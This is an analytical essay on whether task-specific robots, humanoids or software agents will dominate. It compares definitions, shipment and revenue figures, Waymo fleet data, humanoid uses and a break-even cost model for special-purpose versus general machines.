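# Task-specific robots and drones or humanlike AI agents: which will dominate?

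## What is being compared, and what would count as dominance?

Robots are machines that sense and act with some independence. Most robots in use today do one kind of job, such as welding car bodies, moving goods around a warehouse or cleaning floors. Several companies now want to replace that variety with a single human-shaped robot. Other firms sell AI programs that do office work and have no body. Forecasters disagree about which of these will matter most in the coming decades, partly because they are often answering different questions.

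Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive of the humanoid maker Figure, writes in *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* that the world could have either "millions of different types of robots serving unique tasks" or one humanoid that serves millions of tasks. He favors the humanoid because people built the world to fit people, so a robot with two legs, two arms and hands can use it without changes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, calls this the hope of a machine "plug compatible" with a human worker and thinks it will not be realized for decades. Investors have been more optimistic. *Beyond the backflipping humanoid*, a venture investor's column in The Business Times, puts Figure's valuation in September 2025 at $39 billion, against outside estimates of 2026 revenue in the low tens of millions. Even Adcock expects the early jobs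 to be structured and repetitive, the whole project to take decades, and the odds of success to be extremely low.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google, took the other side well before the present wave of humanoids. Lee (2017) wrote that useful robots "won't look like a person". He expected factories that run in the dark, warehouses full of smart forklifts, driverless cars in special lanes and, at home, a speaker or a vacuum cleaner. He argued that mechanical control was improving more slowly than software, and that sensors were often too expensive, too large or too power-hungry. He also argued that a robot with human features would disappoint buyers by leading them to expect human ability. These views rested on a prediction that robots would be unable for decades to learn common sense, creativity or planning by themselves.

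The software prediction now looks wrong. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Astra, OpenAI's latest language model, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connects it to a robotic arm, though OpenAI did not design it for physical work. Lee could still be right about bodies, since Astra paints with an arm and doesn't need legs. According to VentureBeat, he has since called the Chinese firm Unitree the furthest ahead in affordable humanoids, but that doesn't commit him to thinking that humanoids will win.

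### Software, shape, and whether there is a body at all

Adcock and Lee each answer three questions at once: whether the software is narrow or general, whether the body is suited to one task or shaped like a human's, and whether the system needs a body at all. An answer to any one of these settles very little about the others.

Software is narrow if it can do only one job, and general if it can handle jobs nobody prepared it for. Researchers use "generalisation" to mean success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. The Free Press Journal reports a good test from Adcock, in which you tell a robot in an unfamiliar home to have the laundry done before you get back, and see whether it can plan, adapt and finish the work on its own over several hours.

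Terms for bodies need more careful definition. The international standards organisation ISO (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means doing the intended task using the machine's own sensing, without human intervention. The speakers and camera arrays on Lee's list are therefore not robots, and neither is a mechanical arm under teleoperation, which is control by a person at a distance. Firms use teleoperation both to get work done and to record training data. ISO classes remote-controlled arms as "robotic devices", and the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's umbrella body, follows the same rule in its statistics. By that rule, a humanoid whose every movement comes from a hidden operator would not count as a robot, nor would a drone that a pilot steers for the whole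 flight.

"Humanoid" is an even looser term. In a draft revision of its vocabulary, ISO (2025) defines it as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human, and a note adds that this includes moving on lower limbs. Few people outside the standards committees use the word so strictly. Hindustan Times applies it to Reflex, a two-metre machine in Brooklyn with pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal. Brooks applies it to Baxter and Sawyer, two legless models that his former company sold to factories in the thousands. The most workable definition is a robot with a humanlike upper body and arms, though some counts include machines on wheels and others only those with legs. A general-purpose robot is different, because the term covers any robot that can learn many jobs without new hardware, whatever it looks like.

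A software agent is an AI program without a body that pursues a goal over many steps by using computer tools. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a McKinsey Global Institute study, also separates agents from robots but defines both much more broadly. It calls anything that automates nonphysical work an agent and anything that automates physical work a robot.

Six examples show how far the three answers come apart.

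| Example | Software | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | Narrow | Reprogrammable arm with a welding tool |
| Robotaxi | Narrow | Car |
| Self-flying drone | Narrow | Aircraft |
| Humanoid that only moves boxes | Narrow in use | Human-shaped |
| General model driving a simple arm | General | Simple arm |
| Office software agent | General | None |

A welding arm works in a structured environment, a workplace arranged so that the machine meets little variation. The investor in The Business Times points out that it fails if conditions drift. The arm is less specialised than it looks. ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the words "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and the gun on the arm's wrist, the equipment around it and the program turn it into a welder. Those extras, together with installation, safety equipment and changes to the building, make up the integration cost,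 which the buyer pays on top of the price of the machine.

A robotaxi meets far more variation, but it still has one job, which it does only within its operating domain, the stated places and conditions in which it may work. A drone that flies itself along power lines is similar. Both are narrow embodied systems, physical machines that sense and act by themselves within one job. The welding arm barely qualifies, since some arms sense very little and simply repeat a path.

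Digit, a two-legged robot that mostly moves boxes, is hard to classify as either task-specific or general. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes. This is a simple form of manipulation, which means grasping, moving and changing objects by contact. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) calls Digit a "general-purpose humanoid" but defines that term by the robot's form, as having two legs, two arms and a torso. As proof of versatility, the company adds that Digit also stacks totes elsewhere on the floor, but that is still moving boxes. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5* confirms that the current model has mostly handled totes since its first commercial deployments. Its successor should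 eventually unload pallets, feed machines, check the quality of goods and swap its own grippers between jobs, which would make it much less specialized. For now, Digit is humanlike in form but narrow in use, so counting it as a victory for general robots would give it credit for abilities that are still planned.

Astra with its paintbrush is close to the reverse, a general model in a plain body. Roboticists more often use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many also train robots in simulation, because it is quick and cheap, and then run into the simulation gap, the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is used in the real world. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. The robot performs its routine perfectly until an obstacle,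 such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way.

The office agent avoids this problem because it works entirely on a computer. The usual measure of its ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. An office agent counts as humanlike if its makers intend it to take over a person's whole range of work, and so does a general-purpose robot with the same aim. "Humanlike" here refers to the range of work, so a forklift with capable enough AI could qualify, though the humanoid robot Digit currently does not.

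People who bet on humanoids tend to assume that general-purpose software will lead to general-purpose bodies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is one example. In 2025, after reading an Amazon paper on a specialised system for stowing goods, he wrote that the result "should temper our expectations for bipedal robots", at least in the short term. He added that he would have been wrong if bipeds arrived together with a generally capable intelligence. UnHerd's *Why people hate humanoid robots* (2026) recounts that a year later he predicted bipedal robots would begin to do useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028.

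The case for giving general software a human-shaped body is weaker than it looks. *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Wang Xiaogang of the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, who argues that intelligence belongs in the model, "not in a specific robot", and that engineers can then adapt it to different bodies. If so, better software improves forklifts as well as humanoids. The investor in The Business Times goes further and argues that a heavily used, purpose-built machine should still cost less per job even if general robotic intelligence arrived tomorrow. He says his firm invests in such machines, so he is not neutral. General models might eventually run many kinds of specialised machine. In that case, Adcock would be right about the software and Lee about the bodies, and the question "humanoids or task-specific robots?" would have no clear answer.

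### Four ways to keep score

"Dominate" is just as vague. It could refer to the number of machines, their revenue, the hours of human work they replace, or their military and political effect. Advocates pick the measure that suits them. Adcock foresees billions of humanoids, while Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid could generate $30 trillion in revenue, a figure Brooks quotes with some amusement.

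If dominance were measured by number of units, household robots such as vacuum cleaners would rank far above industrial arms. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. It also reports that close to 20 million consumer robots were sold that year, most of them for household chores such as floor cleaning and lawn mowing. That is about 37 consumer robots for every industrial one. The ratio is rough, since the federation treats its service-robot figures as sample data and discourages comparisons between its reports, but no plausible correction would reverse the ranking.

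The gap closes when measured by revenue. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. To match that, 20 million household robots would have to sell for about $835 each on average, and many cost less.

The ranking changes again if we measure hours of work. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing technology could in principle automate 44% of US work hours through agents and 13% through robots of every shape. Robot vacuums count for little by this measure, because most of the sweeping they save is unpaid. Armed drones also count for little, but a few thousand of them in the right place could change the course of a battle, and they would outrank the other three on military effect.

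Each measure can mislead. Unit counts are meaningless for software, since a company can start another copy of an agent in seconds. They are also less meaningful than they seem for humanoids, because more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited by Hindustan Times. Revenue combines different kinds of payment. A factory buys its arms outright, a robotaxi passenger pays for a whole journey, and Digit's customer in Georgia rents the robot as a service. The humanoid market is still small by both measures. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a forecast of nearly 60,000 shipped in 2026, for about $1.6 billion.

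Hours replaced is probably the best single measure for the economic side of the question because it tracks what the machines actually do, but it favors software agents. Yee and colleagues estimate that physical work takes up only about 35% of US work hours, so even perfect robots could not replace more than about a third of the total, while software agents compete for the other two-thirds. Their figures of 44% for agents and 13% for robots describe technical potential, including what researchers have shown only in a laboratory, and are not forecasts. The figures date from November 2025, so the one for agents is more likely too low by now than too high. The 13% combines humanoids with every other kind of robot, so we can't use it to decide between Adcock and Lee.

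Military effect needs a separate score because no total of hours or dollars captures it. Some of the robots being compared are also excluded from military use by their makers, including Figure, which says it will not place its humanoids in military or defence roles.

### Which decades?

The answer may also depend on the date. Cone and McLoughlin (2025), in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, quote two bank forecasts for humanoids. Goldman Sachs expects humanoid makers to sell $38 billion worth of robots in 2035. Morgan Stanley's figure for mid-century is $5 trillion, more than a hundred times as much. The banks probably used different methods, so the two figures do not form a single growth forecast. Still, humanoids would be a modest branch of the machinery business at the 2035 figure and one of the largest industries on earth at the later one.

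It therefore makes sense to split the coming decades at about the mid-2030s. Until then, the contest is mostly between machines that companies already sell or are testing. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics forecast that AI would spread widely through traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years, but that humanoids would not be widely adopted as universal helpers, in factories or in homes, in the near or medium term. Its members include makers of traditional robots, so the forecast deserves some skepticism, but Adcock's own talk of decades supports it.

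After the mid-2030s, much more depends on research that nobody has done yet. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years' time that look like neither today's humanoids nor people, so someone could win a bet on "humanoids" just because the word's meaning had changed. A bet on hours or jobs is harder to win that way. At a recent robotics conference in China, the organisers staged a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that the great majority of the thousands present voted no beforehand, and still more did afterwards. The debate's question is a clear test with a date, but a very demanding one, since humanoids could fail it and still outsell every other kind of robot.

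## How many of each kind are at work today?

Machines built for one job far outnumber humanoids, however the two are defined. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and they installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 7,000 to 16,000.

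Household robots are far more common than either. In its latest survey of service robots (broadly, robots that work outside manufacturing), the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, or about 94,000 a day. The market research firm Counterpoint counted a little over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

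Robotaxis are also few. The size of the leading fleet is known unusually well because Waymo, a sister company of Google, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week that month, according to *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

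| Kind | Number | Period | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | 2025 | Stock in factories | International Federation of Robotics |
| Industrial robots installed | Over 600,000 | 2025 | New units in one year | International Federation of Robotics |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | 2025 | Sales by a sample of suppliers | International Federation of Robotics |
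| Consumer robots | Almost 34.2 million | 2025 | Sales by a sample of suppliers | International Federation of Robotics |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 | 2025 | Sales of robots above 140 cm for commercial use | International Federation of Robotics |
| Humanoids, broad definition | Over 38,000 | January to September 2026 | Shipments, including small and wheeled models | ITHome |
| Waymo robotaxis | 4,488 | November 2026 | Every vehicle under recall | Rivers |
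| Waymo paid rides | Over 500,000 a week | November 2026 | Rounded figure for all cities | dpa-AFX |

Only the industrial stock and the Waymo fleet are counts of existing machines. The rest are sales, shipments or rides, and a robot vacuum sold in 2025 may have gone unused in 2026.

### Machines with one job

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500. The number of industrial robots in use worldwide has more than doubled in seven years.

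The largest group of professional service robots moves goods. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 47% of the professional total. Hospitality robots came second, and most of these guide people around, give out information or let someone attend remotely by video. Professional cleaning robots, mainly for floors, came third. Robots for hospitals and clinics form a separate category, in which sales of surgical robots rose 57% to 8,400.

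The consumer figure is uncertain. The International Federation of Robotics says that sales grew 37% in 2025, which implies about 25 million robots in 2024, but its previous edition gave close to 20 million for that year. A change in the sample of suppliers probably explains the difference. The professional figures are consistent, since the federation had reported almost 200,000 sales for 2024, and growth of 24% gives roughly the new total. The latest sample has only 238 suppliers, so the true totals for both kinds should be higher. The survey may also leave out delivery drones and the robots that Amazon builds for its own warehouses, which would add further to the task-specific total.

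Waymo's fleet count alone does not show how much its service has grown. Waymo (2025) reported 15 million rides for 2025, more than three times the previous year's total, and has since listed 14 cities with public service. Its fleet has grown by almost half in under a year, from just over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). But Sherwood News reported 500,000 paid rides a week in the first half of 2026, and the public figure was the same in November. Either each car is carrying fewer passengers or Waymo has not updated its rounded figure.

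California's regulator publishes better data. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than in September 2025, but only about 8% above the weekly peak it had reached in April.

These numbers are still small for a taxi business. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) notes that Uber handles more than a million passenger trips an hour, so it matches Waymo's published weekly total in about half an hour. The Chinese firms Pony.ai and WeRide also sell robotaxi rides, though not in the United States.

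### Why humanoid counts disagree

There are at least three totals for humanoid robots in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics gives about 7,000. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Omdia, which credits the Chinese company AgiBot with more than 5,100 shipments and over 39% of the market. Those figures imply a total of about 13,000. The highest total is in the title of Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

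Height probably explains much of this gap. The federation counts only humanoids taller than 140 cm, which it describes as machines for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. Many of the best-selling humanoids are small. Counterpoint Research (2026) lists the G1, made by the Chinese firm Unitree, and AgiBot's X series as the main models in the small-humanoid market, and Xataka (2026) reports that more units of the G1 have shipped than of any other model. A count that leaves out small robots and research customers would miss much of what Unitree sells.

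The totals for the first half of 2026 differ even more. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, a count that ChinaTechNews (2026) attributes to Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint counts more than 22,000. ChinaTechNews also reports that a Chinese industry body, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, claims Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000. A second Chinese industry group puts the country's shipments above 40,000, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026). If that figure were right under Counterpoint's definition, China would have shipped more humanoids in six months than Counterpoint counts worldwide in nine months.

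The best-known dispute is over whether wheeled robots count as humanoids. Counterpoint includes machines like AgiBot's G series, which has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base. Xataka reports that Unitree has complained about this for months because it doesn't consider any wheeled robot a humanoid. Unitree has also advertised that it has built 18,000 two-legged robots in all, not counting wheeled ones.

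Unitree has an obvious interest in excluding wheeled robots, since AgiBot keeps outranking it. Counterpoint put AgiBot's shipments at about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree's at just over 7,000. The gap narrowed to roughly 430 robots in the third quarter, when AgiBot had 28.8% of shipments and Unitree had 26.1%. If more than that many of AgiBot's robots had wheels and all of Unitree's had legs, Unitree would have led the quarter by its own definition.

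But the inclusion of wheeled robots can't explain why the totals differ so much, because removing them would lower Counterpoint's figure and move it further from the Chinese groups' claims. The research firms also disagree about Unitree, which sells mainly two-legged robots. TechNode puts its shipments for the half-year at about 5,900, and Counterpoint at more than 7,000. Different definitions can hardly explain that gap, so at least one of the firms must have estimated badly.

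Legs matter less to the contest between general and specialized machines than the ranking dispute suggests, because a two-armed robot on wheels competes for most of the same indoor jobs. Counterpoint's broad count is therefore the most useful, especially as it is broken down by maker and use. The choice of count also doesn't affect the comparison with other robots. Even if Chinese makers kept up a pace of 40,000 every six months, they would ship 80,000 humanoids a year, compared with more than 600,000 industrial robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots.

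### What the humanoids are doing

Most humanoids do not do the jobs their makers advertise. Xataka reports Counterpoint's breakdown by use for the first half of 2026, and multiplying the shares by 22,000 shipments gives a rough number of robots in each category.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
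| Guiding visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses together took fewer than 4,000 humanoid robots in six months. At the 2025 rate, factories install about that many ordinary industrial robots every two or three days. The second-largest use of humanoids is data production, in which they record movements that engineers use to train other robots. This may turn out to be a good investment, but it is only preparation for work.

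TechNode's report seems to contradict this, saying that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. But "commercial" could include renting humanoids out for performances, which Counterpoint describes as a busy market in China. Every use in Counterpoint's breakdown except data production and research adds up to 70.3%. TechNode doesn't define its categories, so the match could be a coincidence, but the two firms may well be describing the same market with different labels.

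IDC (2026), another market research firm, reported in April that more than 85% of humanoid deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours rather than practical jobs. The nearest equivalent figure in Counterpoint's later breakdown is about 80%, so the share doing practical jobs may be growing slightly.

The latest growth has come from service jobs in public places. ITHome reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. Galbot, a smaller Chinese maker, has moved its pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan from a trial to daily operation. UBTECH, which had mostly sold to car and electronics factories, rose to third place, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, exhibitions and guided tours. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, says manufacturing and warehouse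 projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Humanoids have succeeded at guiding visitors, but this is also the main job of the hospitality robots in the International Federation of Robotics' survey, so humanoids are entering a market that plainer machines already serve. ITHome's account of UBTECH suggests that customers might still pay for a human shape at a reception desk because an industrial model can't offer a lifelike face and manner. That advantage is real, but it differs from the usual argument that a human-shaped robot can do any job a person does. The federation says that most current humanoid applications remain specialized and often need teleoperation. Digit's work with totes is one such specialized use.

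### The money, and where software agents fit

Humanoids are also a small business by value. Fortune (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese humanoid orders came to more than 2 billion yuan, or $295 million, in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics puts the value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, more than 50 times as much. Customs data reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) put Chinese exports of robots of all kinds at $1.675 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than five times the humanoid orders for all of 2025.

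The market has grown a lot since then, though it is unclear by how much. The research firm TrendForce estimates that China's humanoid market will reach 15 billion yuan (roughly $2.2 billion) in 2026, according to World Journal. That is more than the $1.6 billion TechRepublic reported for the entire world, even though nearly all the makers are Chinese. By either estimate, the market for industrial robots is still several times larger.

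Investors also value Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, more highly than Figure, the best-known American humanoid maker. Sherwood News reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, about three times Figure's valuation the previous September. Waymo provides half a million paid rides a week.

Software agents can't be counted like a fleet of cars. Their suppliers can report users, revenue, or the share of businesses that have adopted them, but these measures are less exact. Someone who tries an agent once a month counts as a user, and so does someone who gives it most of their work. A business can call itself an adopter when only one team is running a trial.

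Revenue figures are more reliable, but suppliers often report them for a much broader business. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year and credited strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions. This unaudited quarterly figure combines rented computing power with finished software, so agents account for an unknown part of it. We therefore can't compare it directly with the $16.7 billion for industrial robots.

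Growth rates allow a weaker comparison. Industrial robot installations grew 11% in 2025 and professional service robot sales grew 24%, both in units. Alphabet's cloud revenue is growing several times faster. Humanoid shipments grew faster still, by nearly 300% in the first half of 2026, but from only five or six thousand worldwide in the first half of 2025.

### How much work gets done

Neither units nor revenue shows how much human work a machine replaces. Measures of use can also conflict, even for a single fleet. Hubbard finds that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

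Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that Waymo may be preparing new areas, or that cars were badly spread out while freeway service was returning after a pause. The data don't show which explanation is right. Remote staff also still do part of the job, helping stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. These stops rose in line with miles rather than rides, so empty driving also takes staff time.

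Even so, robotaxis clearly replace some paid work. If a human driver would have spent half an hour on each ride, including the pick-up, 500,000 rides a week would take 250,000 hours. That is the work of about 6,000 full-time drivers, or somewhat more than one driver per car. This estimate is rough because the half-hour is an assumption, and the hours worked by remote staff should be subtracted from the total.

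The same calculation gives a less favorable result for humanoids. Agility announced in 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes in commercial use. If a person can move 200 totes an hour, that is about 500 hours, or three months of one worker's time. This is little labor for a celebrated milestone, though Digit has moved more totes since, and other humanoids now work in factories.

Revenue can mislead in the same direction. Morgan Stanley found that many of the Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, for power plants, data centers or entertainment. A state-owned buyer may want to support a national industry as well as get a job done, so we can't infer the value of the robot's work from what the buyer pays. Software revenue has a similar problem, because customers who pay for computing time are charged whether or not the agent finishes the task. Some of the thousand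 robots bound for Chimelong's theme parks may take over from human guides, while others may be extra attractions that replace no hours of human work.

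## When does a special-purpose machine cost less per task than a humanlike one?

A special-purpose machine is usually expensive to set up and cheap to run. A general-purpose robot should cost less to set up, because the buyer gets a finished product instead of paying engineers to design one, but it costs more per task. The special-purpose machine is therefore cheaper when there is enough of the same work to do. How much is enough depends on a few quantities, some of which people often leave out when they argue about humanoids.

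### A break-even model

Suppose a special-purpose station costs A dollars a year in design, installation and capital, whether it works or not, and another m dollars for each task. A general-purpose robot costs g dollars per task, including its purchase price, setup and supervision. For V tasks a year, the station costs A + mV and the robot costs gV. The two totals are equal when

V = A / (g − m)

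and the station is cheaper at any higher volume. If g is no higher than m, the station never pays for itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is $100,000, m is $0.01 and g is $0.10. The robot costs nine cents more per task, so the station needs about 1.11 million tasks a year to make up for its fixed cost. If A halves, the break-even volume also halves, to about 0.56 million. If g halves to $0.05, the break-even volume more than doubles, to 2.5 million, because the gap in running costs shrinks from nine cents to four. If g falls to $0.02, the gap is only one cent and the station needs 10 million tasks a year.

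This helps humanoid makers, because each further saving per task takes more of the market from special-purpose machines than the one before. Savings that both kinds of machine share don't have this effect. If cheaper motors and sensors halved A, m and g, the break-even volume would stay the same. AI that made engineering cheaper would lower A in particular, which would help the special-purpose machine.

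Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, use a similar formula for the smallest production run worth making. They add the fixed cost to the cost of switching to a new product, then divide the total by the price of a unit minus its marginal cost. In their theory, the switching cost falls toward zero as robots get better at generalising, so small runs become profitable. Their formula compares making a product with not making it, whereas the model above compares two ways of doing the same task. All three authors are affiliated with the company LeTau Robotics.

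### Product changes, idle time and resale

The yearly cost of a station depends on how long it stays useful. The $100,000 a year in the example could be a station that costs $250,000 upfront and $50,000 a year in upkeep and runs for five years, ignoring interest. If the product changes after two years and the station becomes scrap, the yearly cost rises to $175,000 and the break-even volume to 1.94 million tasks. If the owner can reuse or sell $100,000 worth of the equipment, the cost is $125,000 a year and the break-even volume is 1.39 million. A reprogrammable arm keeps some of its value, but a fixture shaped to fit one car door is worth little to anyone else.

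Humanoids may go out of date before they can be resold, although they should otherwise hold their value better than special-purpose machines because the next owner can use them for something different. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* announces that the company is retiring all its Figure 02 robots after releasing Figure 03. Falling prices for new humanoids also lower the price of used ones.

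Idle time raises the cost per task of both machines. A station that stands still half the year has a lower V. For the humanoid, idle time raises g, because the owner spreads the purchase price over fewer tasks. If capital accounts for six of the humanoid's ten cents per task and it works only half the planned hours, g rises to $0.16 and the break-even volume falls to about 670,000. But a humanoid can, at least in theory, fill the empty hours with other work.

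A factory with five different jobs, each of 300,000 tasks a year, would need five stations, one for each job. These would cost $515,000, while general robots at ten cents a task would cost $150,000. If the same 1.5 million tasks were all one job, a single station would cost $115,000, less than the general robots. The total number of tasks is the same in both cases, so the cheaper option here depends on how many of them are alike.

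In *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Edwards (2026) cites a leading humanoid developer's cost of several hundred thousand dollars per robot. At that price, a buyer would need to run the robot over several shifts. Edwards, who co-founded the parcel-handling systems developer Plus One Robotics, argues that such a buyer could get more output and a faster payback by spending the same money on specialized automation. That seems right if one job fills all the shifts, but he overlooks the case where several small jobs fill them, and his conclusion doesn't follow there.

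### The dishwasher argument

The best-known argument for specialization, from Moulin's *Beyond the humanoid hype* (2025), compares a humanoid with a dishwasher for doing the dishes. The dishwasher is faster and costs about $1,000, compared with $50,000 to $250,000 for a typical humanoid. Every extra joint, sensor and motor adds to the price, and a dishwasher has few of them. Moulin runs Exotec, which makes specialized warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

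McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators, the motorized units that move the joints, make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, while computers and control hardware make up only 10 to 15%. A robot with fewer joints therefore saves on the most expensive item, and better AI doesn't make joints cheaper.

TechRadar's *Humanoid robots won't be the future*, a column by the chief executive of Bright Machines, argues that a robotic arm, a screwdriver and a smart navigation system will do a better job of screwing a heat sink onto a motherboard than a humanoid costing up to $200,000. Bright Machines sells factory automation, so this too is a seller's view. The investor in The Business Times similarly argues that a humanoid's shoulders, hands and balance system add nothing to the area it mops.

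Moulin also argues that engineers can redesign a process instead of copying the way people do it. A dishwasher, for example, sprays plates with water instead of scrubbing them with mechanical hands. I think this is the more important half of his case. The break-even model doesn't cover it, because that model assumes both machines do the same task. If a redesign removes half the steps, the special-purpose machine saves money even if each step costs the same as it does with a humanoid.

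But a dishwasher doesn't clear the table, load itself or put the plates away. Most of this remaining work needs hands, and a humanoid that could do it would complement the dishwasher. Moulin partly concedes this. He thinks humanoids may make sense in homes and in tight places with unpredictable terrain if they become much cheaper and more capable, which he considers likely over the next decade. His claim that specialized machines will always be the better value applies only to highly structured operations such as warehouses.

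### The built-for-humans argument

RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) presents the opposite case. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruptions, doesn't sell robots, but its reputation depends on rapid disruptions happening. It grants that a cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do and that a fixed arm is better at welding car frames. But it argues that for about the next ten years, mechanical efficiency will matter less than four other factors.

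Adcock points out that buildings and tools already fit the human body. Engineers can train humanoids on recordings of people at work. A software update can prepare a humanoid for a new job, whereas a person needs months or years to retrain. People also find a human-shaped helper more familiar than one shaped like a crab.

In the model, the point about buildings implies that A is large for special-purpose machines and that the equivalent cost for humanoids is close to zero. The point about retraining implies that product changes and idle time barely raise g. If true, both would strongly favour humanoids. But "built for humans" often means only that the floor is flat and the shelves are within reach, which a wheeled robot with a simple arm can handle. RethinkX itself says a robot on wheels may be cheaper in a flat, single-storey warehouse. The case for legs is stronger in places with stairs,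 ladders or cramped machine rooms, but these are a small share of the places where companies currently use robots.

Retraining a robot with new software also works only if its existing hands, strength and sensors suit the new task. A robot needs protection against grease and water in a restaurant kitchen, and much more lifting power on a building site. The Business Times investor argues that each additional use widens the specification and makes the robot more expensive, even when changing the software is free.

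Supporters of humanoids also often cite mass production. One design for many jobs could sell in far larger numbers than a machine for one job, which would spread the engineering cost and lower the price of parts. Edwards accepts this despite his own company's business. He expects Tesla to reach commercially viable prices years ahead of rivals because it has learned to build complicated hardware in volume.

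The economies of scale that humanoid makers hope for would help them compete with a station designed for one factory, since engineers have to repeat the design work for the next customer. Those economies would help little against dishwashers and robot vacuums, which are already mass-produced. The best openings for humanoids are therefore the many small jobs for which nobody makes a standard machine.

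Fang and colleagues suggest a further benefit of automation that cost per task leaves out. A factory that automates 70% of its work still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable temperatures and shift schedules for its remaining workers. Fang and colleagues estimate that these needs disappear only when robots can do between 90 and 98% of the handling work, depending on the industry. If so, automating the last few jobs saves more than their wages, and those are the jobs least likely to have a special-purpose machine. The estimate comes from a theoretical framework, though, and humanoids are still far from running a factory without human workers.

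### Do humanoids avoid integration cost?

The built-for-humans argument depends heavily on integration cost. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs cites McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar's estimate, given to The Wall Street Journal, that only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots pays for the machine. The rest goes on safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment.

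By Kelkar's ratio, a $50,000 arm would need another $200,000 of integration spending. A humanoid that needed no integration could therefore sell for $250,000, the top of Moulin's price range, and match the arm's total cost. If the humanoid avoided only half of the integration spending, it would have to sell for $150,000 or less to compete.

Humanlike robots could save some money because they are light. According to Jacobs, Tesla's Optimus weighs 125 pounds and Unitree's G1 weighs 77, so they should need less protection around them than a heavy industrial arm. But a light robot can still be unsafe, and a two-legged one can fall over. Hindustan Times points out that a machine strong enough for arduous physical work is probably a danger to people nearby. Making the robot weaker or slower can reduce the danger, but then it can do fewer jobs or costs more per task.

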